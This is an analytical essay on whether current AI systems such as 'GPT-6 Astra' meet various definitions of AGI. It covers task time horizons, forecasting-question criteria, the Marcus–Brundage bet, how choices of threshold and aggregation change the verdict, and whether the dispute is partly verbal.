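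Huxiu's figures for GPT-6 Astra probably belong to an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Huxiu says Astra completes tasks that take a person 12 hours with 50% success, and 70-minute tasks with 80% success. METR first put Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours and 63 minutes, then corrected a mistake in its calculations, and in March 2026 Cotra gave the 50% figure as about 12 hours. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that, according to METR's November update, Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task AI can complete now doubles about every 3.6 months. From 2019 to 2025, it doubled about every seven months.

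Estimates for such long tasks are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that were hard enough. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and relied on estimates for the rest. The November update added longer tasks. The time a task takes people is also an imperfect guide to how difficult it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

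### From succeeding once to doing it dependably

Few employers would keep someone who failed at half of their tasks, so the higher success rates matter more for a job. Suppose a job has twenty steps and an AI does each one correctly 95% of the time. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the AI has about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of getting all twenty right. To finish the whole job correctly 95% of the time, it could make only about one error in every 390 steps.

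Checking helps a lot. If the AI notices and fixes four out of five of its errors, each step is correct 99% of the time and the whole job succeeds 82% of the time. People also make plenty of mistakes at work, and they manage largely because they or their colleagues catch the errors.

Errors may also not be independent. At the other extreme, an AI could get every step right in 95% of jobs and every step wrong in the remaining 5%. It would still get 95% of steps right overall but would complete 95% of jobs instead of 36%.

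METR's figures suggest that AI's failures cluster in particular tasks. If errors came at a constant rate per hour of human work, a system with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would succeed on a *t*-hour task with probability 0.5^(*t*/12). The table compares these probabilities with a logistic curve through Huxiu's two figures. The values for 90% and 99% are extrapolations. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks.

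| Success rate | Logistic curve | Constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 70 minutes | 3 hours 52 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| 99% | 19 seconds | 10 minutes |

The logistic curve falls much faster, which means the model fails at some short tasks while succeeding at some long ones. METR saw this with GPT-5. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) noted that its horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

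An employer who can tell in advance which tasks an AI will get right can benefit by giving it those tasks and leaving the rest to people. But someone with a job has to deal with whatever comes up, including tasks they are bad at, or at least know when to ask for help. An AI that fails unpredictably at short tasks is therefore further from doing a job than its 50% horizon suggests.

### Employment

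If AI could already do most jobs, we might expect to see the effect in employment statistics, but the figures Huxiu cites are mixed. In a European Central Bank survey, companies that used AI heavily were more likely to be adding staff. However, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than expected.

These figures are weak evidence in either direction. Companies take years to adopt new technology because they have to reorganise the work, connect their software and decide who is liable for mistakes. Astra had been out for only three months by December, so even if it could do most jobs, most employers would not have had time to find out. A fall in employment would not prove that AI is generally intelligent. Mechanical looms put many weavers out of work without being intelligent, and companies sometimes stop hiring because of what they expect AI to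 do.

### Most people cannot do most jobs

The main objection to using work as the test of general intelligence is that nobody applies that test to people. A bus driver who cannot audit a bank still has general intelligence. Nobody could meet the charter's standard alone, so it has the same problem as other thresholds that exclude most people.

MIRI admitted that no single human could pass exams for a long list of jobs. It replied that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all of them if they had a lifetime to train for each, and that an AGI should be able to train much faster. This argument relies on exceptional people and an impossible number of lifetimes, so it cannot show that the charter's standard is a fair comparison with an ordinary adult.

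A more modest reply is that, with training, most adults could do many jobs they don't do now. The bus driver could probably learn to run a warehouse, answer a company's phones or manage a small shop. This fits Nilsson's original proposal, which required a system that people could teach, and it means the ability to learn on the job matters more than the number of skills a system starts with. AI starts with knowledge that would take a person years to acquire. But a new employee who forgets to schedule staff once will rarely forget again, while an AI that doesn't retain what it learns may repeat the mistake.

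Tests of work also need to separate ability from the other reasons for hiring. A hospital may refuse to employ a brilliant surgeon who has no licence, and some customers will always prefer a human therapist. Price can distort the result in AI's favour, because a company may choose a $6-an-hour system over a better worker who costs $60. The fairest test would put an AI and some newly hired people into the same ordinary jobs, with the same training and authority, and compare their work. Ng's test would come close to this if its human participants were new to the job and the test lasted for months instead of days.

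## Tests written down in advance and how current systems score

Ng's job test keeps the job secret until the test begins, but other people published their criteria years before any system could meet them. Publishing early is fairer to both sides because it prevents people who think AGI has arrived from picking only the tasks that GPT-6 Astra does well, and prevents sceptics from adding a new task each time a model succeeds.

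Fixed criteria have drawbacks too. Developers can train a model for a published test, but not for a secret one like Ng's. Old criteria also depend on guesses about which tasks would require general intelligence, and those guesses can be wrong, as they were about chess.

### The question about "weakly general" AI

The best-known example is on the forecasting site Metaculus, where one of the site's founders, Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked when somebody would announce a single AI system that could do four things:

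- **Conversation:** pass a typed Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver Loebner Prize, an award for a program that judges could not tell from a person.
- **Language puzzles:** score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", for example, "it" must be the trophy.
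- **School exam:** do as well as the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages and having trained on fewer than ten SAT exams.
- **Video game:** learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and "explore all 24 rooms" after practising for the equivalent of under 100 hours.

AI has met the second and third criteria in substance. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics, above the roughly 600 required, and 87.5% on a large set of Winograd schemas. Newer models very probably score above 90%. The training data must also contain fewer than ten SAT exams, but outsiders cannot confirm that a model meets this limit because developers train on so much text from the internet.

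The video game has a similar problem. *Montezuma's Revenge* is hard for AI because a player has to do many things in the right order before earning any points. In *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a tester tried the game on Operator, an early OpenAI agent that worked through a web browser, and concluded that it satisfied the criterion "per its original intention" but struggled with the exact challenge. This reading is generous, because the tester treated Operator as if it had poor eyesight and looked for conditions in which it could succeed. Given Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a current model could probably learn the game, but Astra received those games as text, and this criterion requires playing from the screen image.

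The main dispute is about the conversation criterion. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that it is the hardest of the four because it is the only one in which judges try to expose the machine. Metaculus's administrators read it as requiring reasonably well-informed judges, since judges in past Loebner contests had asked the programs Winograd schemas. GPT-4.5 beat real people in the 2025 Turing test study, but its interrogators were students and paid volunteers who mostly made small talk. One can therefore reasonably say that AI has passed a Turing test but not this one.

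Either a public demonstration or a confident, credible statement from a developer that its system meets the criteria would resolve the question. Greg Brockman's welcome to "the AGI era" does not count because it did not mention these four tasks. If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts decide by majority vote.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed the question as pending on 4 September 2026, the day after Astra's release. In late November the site was still filing news as relevant to the forecast.

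Surprisingly, the forecast date has moved later. When about 1,600 people had made predictions, the median in Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was 2026. By late October 2025, with about 1,700 forecasters, Anthony's question showed an estimate of October 2027. Forecasters more likely came to doubt that anyone would soon run all four tests on one system and get the judges to accept the result than became more pessimistic about AI's abilities, since models improved a great deal during this period.

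### The question about general AI

A second Metaculus question drops the word "weakly" and sets harder criteria. The conversation lasts two hours and includes images and audio, and the judges ask difficult questions designed to expose the machine. The system must also average at least 90% on the MMLU quiz, with no subject below 75%, and solve on the first attempt 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark. It must also control a robot that can assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car from instructions written for people.

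Current models write code well enough that they can very probably meet the programming criterion. The quiz also looks easy, since leading models averaged about 90% by late 2024, but the minimum for each subject could be harder to meet. Researchers who checked a sample of the MMLU's virology questions in 2024 found errors in more than half. A system that knew virology perfectly might score below 75% because of errors in the answer key.

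No AI is known to have passed the two-hour conversation test. AI Forecast Ledger marks a separate forecast, that AI will pass the Turing test by 2029, as on track but not yet a hit.

The robotic criterion is the furthest from being met. The nearest evidence is an Anthropic experiment with a four-legged robot, which Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 466*. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 could not do any of the tasks alone, and people working with its help took 181 minutes to complete the set. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, working alone, took 9 minutes and 35 seconds to do every task except repositioning a ball, which it failed.

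This is fast progress for a model that Anthropic did not build to control robots. But Opus 4.7 still failed the ball task, and walking a robot up to a ball is much easier than fitting small parts together, which requires fine finger control and the ability to notice when a piece has gone in crooked.

*When will the first general AI system*, a copy of the question on the prediction market Manifold, lists three ways it can resolve: a demonstration that meets all the criteria, a credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote of the question's author and two experts. In October 2025 the estimate was June 2033, with a range from October 2028 to June 2045. In March 2026 it was September 2032, according to Longterm Wiki's *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Forecasters therefore expected general AI about five years after "weakly general" AI. Much of that gap probably comes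 from the robot requirement, since the written criteria are close to being met.

### Ten tasks for the end of 2027

At the end of 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Brundage expected rapid progress and gave Marcus odds of 10 to 1, which makes sense only for someone at least 91% sure of winning. The judges have not ruled on any of the tasks, so the statuses in the table are estimates for December 2026.

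| | Task | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watch a new film, follow the plot and answer questions about the characters without making anything up | Plausible but unproven |
| 2 | Read a new novel and answer similar questions, going beyond the literal text | Plausible but unproven |
| 3 | Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts | Often done, reliability unproven |
| 4 | Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Mostly met |
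| 5 | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Often done, reliability unproven |
| 6 | Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description | Unproven |
| 7 | Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help | Not met |
| 8 | Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help | Not met |
| 9 | Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries with little or no human help | Disputed |
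| 10 | Turn proofs written in ordinary mathematical language into a form that a computer can check | Very probably met |

The evidence is strongest for the tenth task. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is written in Lean, and Astra formalised and verified another model's work on the Navier–Stokes equations. Both proofs came from AI rather than the existing literature, but formalising them takes much the same skill.

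Models have also made good progress with games. ARC-AGI-3 is the best evidence because its games were new to the players. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* for the first time, after about 112,000 steps, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). That took persistence, but the game is from the 1990s and many guides to it are online. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers benchmark* recommends fairly obscure games for this reason. James, in *[SOLVED!] My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5*, wrote a new game. The player has to find three keys in a ten-room dungeon, and must work out that a crank in one room rotates another room. Claude Opus 5 solved it. These results fall a little short of "almost any" new game because none of the tests include fast games that depend on reflexes.

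The tests on films and novels are harder to judge. GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing under the ten-domain framework but did badly on working memory, which includes answering questions about a long film. The judges also have to decide what a good answer is when people disagree about an ending. One of the two bettors told a reader who raised this that a great answer might be "hard to say, here are some considerations in each direction".

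For biographies, legal briefs and code, the difficulty is reliability. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, identified the maker of an anonymous sketchbook from 1808 in 22 minutes and found a new archival source on the way. Research like that is harder than writing most obituaries. But a reader of the bet pointed out that its terms do not address repeatability, so a single brief without invented cases could be a fluke. This is a serious gap, because a lawyer who submits an invented case even once a year is in trouble. The coding task does require reliability, and models can now finish programming work that takes people about a week, but few human programmers could write 10,000 lines without a bug either. Another reader noted that the difficulty also depends on the program, since a compiler is much harder to write than a blogging site of the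 same length.

There is no good evidence that AI can write the book or the screenplay. Readers have preferred AI's writing in excerpts of up to 450 words, but a prize-winning book has to stay coherent for hundreds of pages. Whether AI has passed the discovery task depends on what the judges count as science. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is important enough, but Alpöge guided the search, so the human involvement was more than "little". An internal Claude model settled the invariant subspace problem with much less help, but it is not obvious that this result is paradigm-shifting, and there is no Nobel Prize for mathematics.

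Marcus pointed to these ten tasks in his reply to Jensen Huang in September. Forrester complains that Marcus helped write *A Definition of AGI* and then shifted the debate to a more demanding list. The complaint about timing is unfair, because the bet is older than the definition and Marcus could not have designed it to exclude Astra. But Forrester is right that the list is more demanding. Three of the tasks require work at the level of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel. A system needs eight successes to pass, so it has to do at least one of those three, and nearly every human who has ever lived would fail.

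The list was meant only to provide strong evidence of generality, and eight successes would do that. Fewer than eight would settle the bet, but the system could still have general intelligence.

### Older proposals

The AGI Society made a wider comparison in its September review, with a table that sets Astra's results beside tests researchers have proposed since Turing. Several of the older ones involve acting in the world:

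- The Coffee Test, often attributed to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, asks a machine to go into a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee, as Scientific American describes.
- The Robot Student Test, which Ben Goertzel proposed, asks a robot to enrol at a university, take the same classes as the other students and earn a degree.
- The Piaget-MacGyver Room asks a system to pass any test that someone can build from the objects in a room. Its designers know in advance what the room will contain, but not what the test will be.
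- Nilsson's employment test asks it to do people's jobs.

The review also includes the Lovelace Test, which a system passes by creating something that its designers cannot explain from how they built it. For this test and the Turing Test, the table cites evidence from earlier GPT models instead of results for Astra.

The society says that Astra has not been directly evaluated on other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. The scores it does list, such as 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, all come from work at a computer, so they cannot show whether Astra could find the coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen or get through three years of lectures.

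Nobody has given Astra a robot and sent it to university, and it would take years to find out whether it could graduate. Untried tests like this one don't count as failures, but a supporter of Brockman's claim can't count them as passes either. Some of them also measure abilities that Astra has shown little sign of having.

### Which kinds of criterion AI has met

Current AI does best on criteria that people can specify fully and check quickly, such as school mathematics, language puzzles, programming problems, formal proofs and games with a clear way to win. The criteria it has not yet met include handling objects, producing long works of art and withstanding two hours of expert questioning. Evidence is usually missing for tests that require a system to succeed almost every time.

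The newer lists barely test some of AI's most important weaknesses. Neither Metaculus question tests whether a system remembers what it learned a month earlier, and none of the ten tasks requires it to keep doing a job over time. A reader of the bet proposed a better test, in which a system would do everything an IT department does for a month without human help. The Robot Student Test and the employment test would also reveal a lack of lasting memory. Both predate language models, and when they were written there was no reason to assume a machine would work only in text.

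Among the tests here, there are two clear cases in which the people who ran a test played down what a pass had shown, though some people suggest that every test loses its meaning once a machine passes it. ARC Prize did so with Astra, The Next Web reports, but it had given the same warning before Astra existed, so it did not change its standard after the pass. Bergen did so after GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test. Turing had meant that test to stand in for the question of whether machines can think, so its interpretation has changed.

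On the SAT and *Montezuma's Revenge*, by contrast, AI has arguably done what the author intended without satisfying the exact wording. Strict wording prevents people from arguing that a system has passed when it hasn't, but it can also keep a question open because of a detail that no longer matters.

### One system or several

Both Metaculus questions require one system to meet every criterion. The wording that Our World in Data (2023) reproduces says the system must "not simply be cobbled together as a set of sub-systems". If *s* stands for a system and *c* for a criterion, the difference is between these two claims:

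∀*c* ∃*s*: *s* meets *c*

∃*s* ∀*c*: *s* meets *c*

The claim that each criterion is met by at least one system is weaker than the claim that a single system meets them all. Suppose four programs each pass a different one of four tests. The weaker claim is then true, even though no program has passed more than one test. Generality is about the range of a single mind, so only the stronger claim is relevant to AGI.

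Many of the successes cited in this debate came from different systems. GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test, Claude Opus 4.7 controlled the robot and finished *Pokémon Red*, and Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games. The AGI Society also points out that the Navier–Stokes proof did not come from Astra. Its review lists Waymo's comparison of its cars' crash rates with those of human drivers, but a good record for Waymo's cars is not evidence of how well Astra drives. A specialised system such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, could perhaps complete Marcus and Brundage's discovery task, as a reader suggested, but it cannot follow a film.

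This matters less for language models than it did for the older programs. A new model usually keeps most of its predecessors' abilities, so Claude Opus 5 can probably finish *Pokémon Red* too. The line between one system and several is also less clear when a model can use other programs as tools. Metaculus says the system should be integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an exam question, or to report its progress and name the objects on the screen while it plays. A language model that used a chess program and could discuss the game might qualify, much as a person can use a calculator.

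The single-system rule does not guarantee generality, because a developer could satisfy it with one narrow model trained specifically on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and *Montezuma's Revenge*. But the rule would be easy to apply to existing models. Someone could give the four "weakly general" tests to a current model with no special training for them, use the same harness throughout, and publish everything the model did. The SAT and the language puzzles would take an afternoon and the game at most 100 hours of play, so the hardest part would be finding judges who know how to question a machine.

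## How the choice of threshold decides the answer

Even if somebody ran every test in this debate on a single system and published the results, people who accepted all of them could still disagree about whether the system was AGI. Going from test results to a verdict requires six choices:

- which tasks to include
- how much weight to give each task
- which people to compare the system with
- how often the system must succeed
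- how to combine the results
- what harness, tools, time and money the system and the people may use

### Ten verdicts on one system

The table describes an invented system. "Skilled workers" means people whose jobs depend on the ability in question, such as translators for translation and temporary staff for learning a new job.

| Ability | Random adults it beats | Skilled workers it beats | Routine tasks it gets right |
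|---|---|---|---|
| Answering factual questions | 98% | 90% | 97% |
| Solving mathematics problems | 97% | 75% | 99.5% |
| Writing computer programs | 96% | 65% | 95% |
| Translating documents | 95% | 55% | 99.2% |
| Drafting letters and reports | 85% | 45% | 98% |
| Giving practical advice | 70% | 35% | 93% |
| Using office software | 55% | 40% | 85% |
| Reading social situations | 35% | 15% | 80% |
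| Keeping track of a long project | 15% | 5% | 50% |
| Learning a new job | 5% | 5% | 30% |

The system beats most adults at seven of the ten abilities, so it passes a simple majority test. The next table shows whether it still passes when we change one choice at a time.

| Threshold | Result | AGI? | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beats most random adults at most abilities | 7 of 10 | Yes | Starting point |
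| Same, with five physical skills added at which it beats nobody | 7 of 15 | No | Tasks |
| Same as the first, but the last three abilities count triple | 44% of the weight | No | Weights |
| Beats most skilled workers at most abilities | 4 of 10 | No | Reference human |
| Same, with a better harness | 6 of 10 | Yes | Harness |
| Same as the first, but it must also get 99% of routine tasks right | 2 of 10 | No | Success rate |
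| Same, but 90% is enough | 6 of 10 | Yes | Success rate |
| Beats more than half of random adults on average | 65% | Yes | Aggregation rule |
| Beats more than half of random adults at its weakest ability | 5% | No | Aggregation rule |
| Same as the first, but the adults may use a search engine and translation software | 5 of 10 | No | People's tools |

Two rows need further assumptions. The first is that the better harness, which lets the system consult earlier documents and keep its reasoning between steps, raises the share of skilled workers it beats to 55% at both drafting and office software. The second, used in the last row, is that the adults' tools reduce the share the system beats to 45% at factual questions and 48% at translation.

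A limit on cost could also reverse the first verdict. Suppose the system writes programs and uses office software well only when doing so costs more than a person's wages. Under a threshold that rules out such spending, it would be ahead at only five abilities, which is not a majority.

The table shows that two people can agree about everything the system can do and still give opposite answers about whether it is AGI. The count of four yeses and six noes is not evidence against AGI, because anyone could add more rows of either kind.

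The required success rate has a large effect on real systems too. Their 80% time horizons are much shorter than their 50% time horizons. A 99% requirement can be unfair if it applies only to AI, since most adults don't solve 99% of mathematics problems or give good advice 99% of the time. But an employer can expect almost anyone to copy an address correctly 99% of the time, so the fair rate depends on the task.

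Most of these choices matter so much because the first system's abilities are uneven. A system that beat 65% of random adults at each of the ten abilities would have the same average, but it would also pass if judged by the majority of its abilities, by its weakest ability or by an average with any weights.

The answer for real AI systems has also depended on the threshold. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* examines the claim that AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim could succeed if AI only had to beat such an adult on a broad enough set of tasks. It failed if AI had to match the same adult across the full range of mental abilities, because AI had serious gaps, such as in long-term memory. Both versions compare AI with the same adult, so the different answers come from how they combine the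 results.

The claim also failed in 2025 if AGI meant learning unfamiliar things efficiently, because AI did badly on ARC-AGI-2. Newer models have nearly solved that benchmark. New evidence like this can change whether AI meets a given threshold, but it is not a reason to choose one threshold over another.

### What an average assumes

Averaging scores is a compromise between counting wins and looking only at the weakest ability, but one assumption behind it is that equal gains in different scores represent equal improvements. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, points out that putting a legal score and a quantitative score on the same scale does not make this true. The assumption may also fail within one ability. If skill follows a bell curve, going from beating 94% of adults to beating 99% takes about six times as much improvement as going from 50% to 55%, but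 an average counts both as five points.

Averaging also assumes that strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. Reynolds accepts this for a score that only describes overall performance, but not for every use. In legal research, for example, skill with numbers does not make up for citing a source that nobody can find. Fourati objects to averaging the ten domain scores for a similar reason.

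Even when an average gives every ability the same weight, abilities with more varied scores have more influence on how systems rank. If several systems all score between 90 and 95 in mathematics but between 20 and 80 in social understanding, their ranking by average score will depend almost entirely on social understanding.

The choice of tasks would matter less if all of AI's abilities improved together. Reynolds cites a study of 591 models in which those that did well on one of 12 tests tended to do well on the others. But Reynolds also cites a preliminary analysis suggesting that this pattern has weakened. On four benchmarks, a single underlying factor accounted for 92% of the variation between models in 2023 and 2024, but only 64% after the arrival of models that reason at length before answering. If that is right, the choice of tests now has more effect on how models compare.

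Passing every test on a long list would not settle whether a system is general, because generality also concerns tasks that are not on the list. Success in law, mathematics and programming could mean that a system has general ability, or only that it is good at short tasks that come with all the necessary information. These two hypotheses predict the same results on the list but different results in a job that lasts for months, so we would have to test the system on long tasks to choose between them.

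### One person or ten specialists

Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, note that "human" in AI companies' definitions could mean the best person at each task, a randomly selected person, an average, or humanity as a whole. Expert surveys have a similar problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a common survey definition that requires AI to do most jobs "at least as well as a typical human". Taken literally, this is a low bar, because a typical human cannot perform surgery or fly a plane. The definition presumably means a typical member of each profession, which is a much higher bar.

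Todd prefers to compare AI with skilled people, since they are the ones employers hire. Todd says the human level matters because AI that could do almost everything people can do would be less like a tool and more like an expansion of the workforce, and might cause explosive economic growth. Whether AI could have that effect depends on how it compares with the people who now do the work.

The opposing argument is that no single person has all the skills the skilled-worker threshold requires. It compares the invented system with a different specialist for each task, such as a translator at translation and a programmer at programming, for a total of ten people.

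We can also compare the invented system with one typical specialist at a time. Assume that each specialist is average for their profession in their own field and average among all adults at everything else. The system beats the translator at seven of the ten abilities, including translation. It beats the professional writer at six, because it loses at drafting as well as at its three weakest abilities. It beats each of the ten specialists at six or more abilities. But if we compare it at each ability with the specialist in that field, it wins only four of the ten comparisons.

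This is a strong objection to using the skilled-worker threshold as a test of human-level intelligence. A typical translator would reach the median skilled level in only one ability, so the threshold would exclude the people it uses for comparison. *A Definition of AGI* avoids the problem by comparing AI with one well-educated individual rather than with the combined skills of all such people. It calls its subject "human-level AI", as opposed to "economy-level AI".

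A defender of the skilled comparison could reply that one AI model can do the work of many specialists, since a company can run one copy as a translator and another as a programmer. That is a good reason to expect a model that passes to have large economic effects, but it does not show that a model that fails is less general than a person.

Both comparisons are useful, but they answer different questions. A company that wants to replace its translators should compare the AI with translators, and whether those translators can also write programs is irrelevant. An economist who wants to know how much work AI could take over must make the same comparison for every occupation. Someone who wants to know whether a system's abilities are as broad as a person's should compare it with one person at a time.

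### What "The Relativity of AGI" proves

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) tries to prove mathematically that a system can be general only relative to a particular set of tasks and the weight given to each. The paper treats AGI as a relation between a system, a family of tasks, a probability distribution that weights those tasks, a way of scoring performance, and a limit on resources such as time and computing power.

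A system must then meet nine requirements, which include adapting to new tasks, using tools and judging its own chances of success. The simplest is breadth. Draw a task τ at random according to the weights, and let Π(τ) be the system's score on it. If θ is the required score and δ is the share of failures that the threshold tolerates, the system has enough breadth when

P(Π(τ) ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

Majumdar's first theorem states that a system can count as AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. The proof takes one task the system does well and one it does badly, and sets the required score between the two results. The system then passes if all the weight is on the first task and fails if all of it is on the second. The argument holds for breadth, but its conclusion was almost part of the definition. The proof also uses weights that nobody would defend, because a test with only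 one task doesn't measure generality.

Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small shift in the weights can reverse a verdict. The proof does not establish this, because it needs a shift larger than the share of failures that the threshold tolerates. For example, if a threshold tolerates failure on 10% of tasks by weight and a system fails on 2%, more than 8 percentage points of weight must move to reverse the verdict. A tiny shift is enough only if the system is already at the limit. The proof of a later theorem about robustness has a similar flaw, because its last step works only if the threshold tolerates no failures.

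In the invented example, the abilities at which the system beats most random adults carry 70% of the weight. To take away its majority, someone would have to shift at least 20 percentage points of weight to the other abilities. People could therefore disagree about whether it has a majority only if their weights were very different.

A system's average score on a finite list of tasks depends on how the tasks are weighted. The lowest average it can get is its score on its weakest task, because the least favourable weighting puts all the weight there. For the invented system, that task is learning a new job, where it beats 5% of adults. Anyone who insists that AGI must pass under every possible weighting is therefore applying the weakest-ability rule, perhaps without realising it.

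However, Majumdar accepts that a claim about AGI can allow only some weightings. Suppose people agree only that each of the ten abilities should count for between 5% and 20% of the total. The share of random adults that the invented system beats on average could then be anywhere from 44% to 81%, so they might still disagree about whether it passes. If they narrow the range to between 8% and 12%, the lowest possible average is 59%, so they would all agree that the system passes, even if they chose different weights within that range.

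Majumdar concludes that claims about AGI are undefined unless they specify the tasks and conditions. This is too strong for ordinary language. People can call a friend healthy without saying how much the heart counts relative to the lungs, and others usually understand them. The claim that AGI has arrived is incomplete rather than meaningless, and the speaker can complete it by explaining which tasks and which people they have in mind.

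Majumdar also argues that no program could read the code of any possible system and always tell correctly whether it is AGI. The argument relies on Rice's theorem, which rules out a general method for answering any non-trivial question about a program's behaviour from its code. Even if Majumdar is right, this matters little here, because people judge AI by testing it. They could in principle run a system on every task in a finite list, with a time limit for each.

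### Whether the dispute is only about words

If two people agree about everything a system does but disagree about whether it is AGI, they may only be arguing about a word. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers suggests testing this by banning the word and seeing whether the two sides can still state something they disagree about.

Chalmers illustrates verbal disputes with a story from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves to keep the tree between them. Some people say the man goes round the squirrel and others say he doesn't, but they all agree about how the man and the squirrel moved. If they stop using the phrase "go round", their disagreement disappears.

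When people disagree about what something is, Chalmers recommends replacing the word for it with numbered versions. AGI₁ could mean AI that is better than most adults at most mental tasks, and AGI₂ could mean AI that has all the mental faculties of a healthy adult. If the ten abilities are a fair sample of mental tasks, both sides can agree that the invented system is AGI₁ but not AGI₂. If they also agree about what it will be able to do next year and how it will affect people, their dispute is only about the word "AGI".

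A public quarrel in December 2025 was partly about what counts as general intelligence. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was leaving Meta, said that there was no such thing as general intelligence because human intelligence is highly specialised. Demis Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Both used chess as an example, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. LeCun said that people are terrible at chess compared with machines, while Hassabis said it was amazing that people had invented the game at all.

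Both points about chess can be true. Hassabis also accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, so neither of them thought people are equally good at everything. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that both had said at Davos that large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence, so their views on that question were closer than their argument about the word "general" suggested.

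Other disagreements survive the ban on the word "AGI":

- **Future training:** Will more of the same training close the remaining gaps, such as the lack of lasting memory, or will developers need new methods? LeCun says that language models reaching human-level intelligence is "just not going to happen".
- **Workarounds:** Can notes and other software make up for missing abilities over months of work, or only over hours and days?
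- **Untested tasks:** How well do high scores predict what a system will do in situations that nobody has tested?
- **Ordinary tasks:** Does AI beat most people at the reading and writing they do every day? Nobody has tested this on a representative sample.
- **Timing:** When will AI be able to do particular kinds of work without supervision? Todd, for example, gives about a 25% chance that AI able to automate AI research will exist before 2029.

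Evidence could help answer all of these questions, and people can ask them without using the word "AGI". Todd would ideally replace the word with more precise terms, and mentions milestones defined by the forecasting group AI Futures, such as an "Automated Coder" that could replace an AI project's entire programming staff. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* similarly attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive to differing definitions, but finds that real factual disputes remain.

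Chalmers also recognises that verbal disputes can have serious consequences, especially in law and contracts. Fletcher and Khan describe leaked documents that tied AGI to $100 billion in profits in Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and a lawsuit in which Elon Musk claimed that GPT-4 was already a form of AGI. Here the definition of AGI can affect who gets money or control, even if everyone agrees about what the model can do. But the parties to a contract can define AGI however they like, and a profit target is a poor guide to whether a system is intelligent.

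### Borders that blur up close

"AGI" would still be vague even if everyone used it in roughly the same sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* explains that a term is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases. For example, two people may know somebody's exact height and still disagree about whether that person is tall, and measuring again would not help.

"Intelligent" is vague in more ways than "tall" because it involves more than one quantity. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses it as an example of a word that leaves open which qualities matter. D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023), in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, find that words of this kind, such as "healthy", often allow more than one acceptable way to combine the underlying qualities. Setting an exact pass mark for every ability would therefore still leave "AGI" vague, because people could combine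 the results differently.

One theory of vagueness, supervaluationism, treats a statement as true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise, and false if it is false on all of them. A pocket calculator meets no acceptable definition of AGI, while a system that dependably outperformed the best specialist at every task would meet all of them. The invented system passes some of the ten thresholds in the table and fails others, so if all ten are acceptable, the statement that it is AGI is neither true nor false. To get a definite answer, someone would have to show that either all the thresholds it passes or all the thresholds it fails are unacceptable.

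Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compares approaching AGI to driving to the San Francisco Bay Area, whose borders become unclear only as the driver gets close. A driver leaving Chicago can head in the right direction without knowing which outlying towns are part of the Bay Area. Similarly, the AI systems of 2010 fell so far short of every serious threshold that people could talk about AGI without noticing how differently they understood it.

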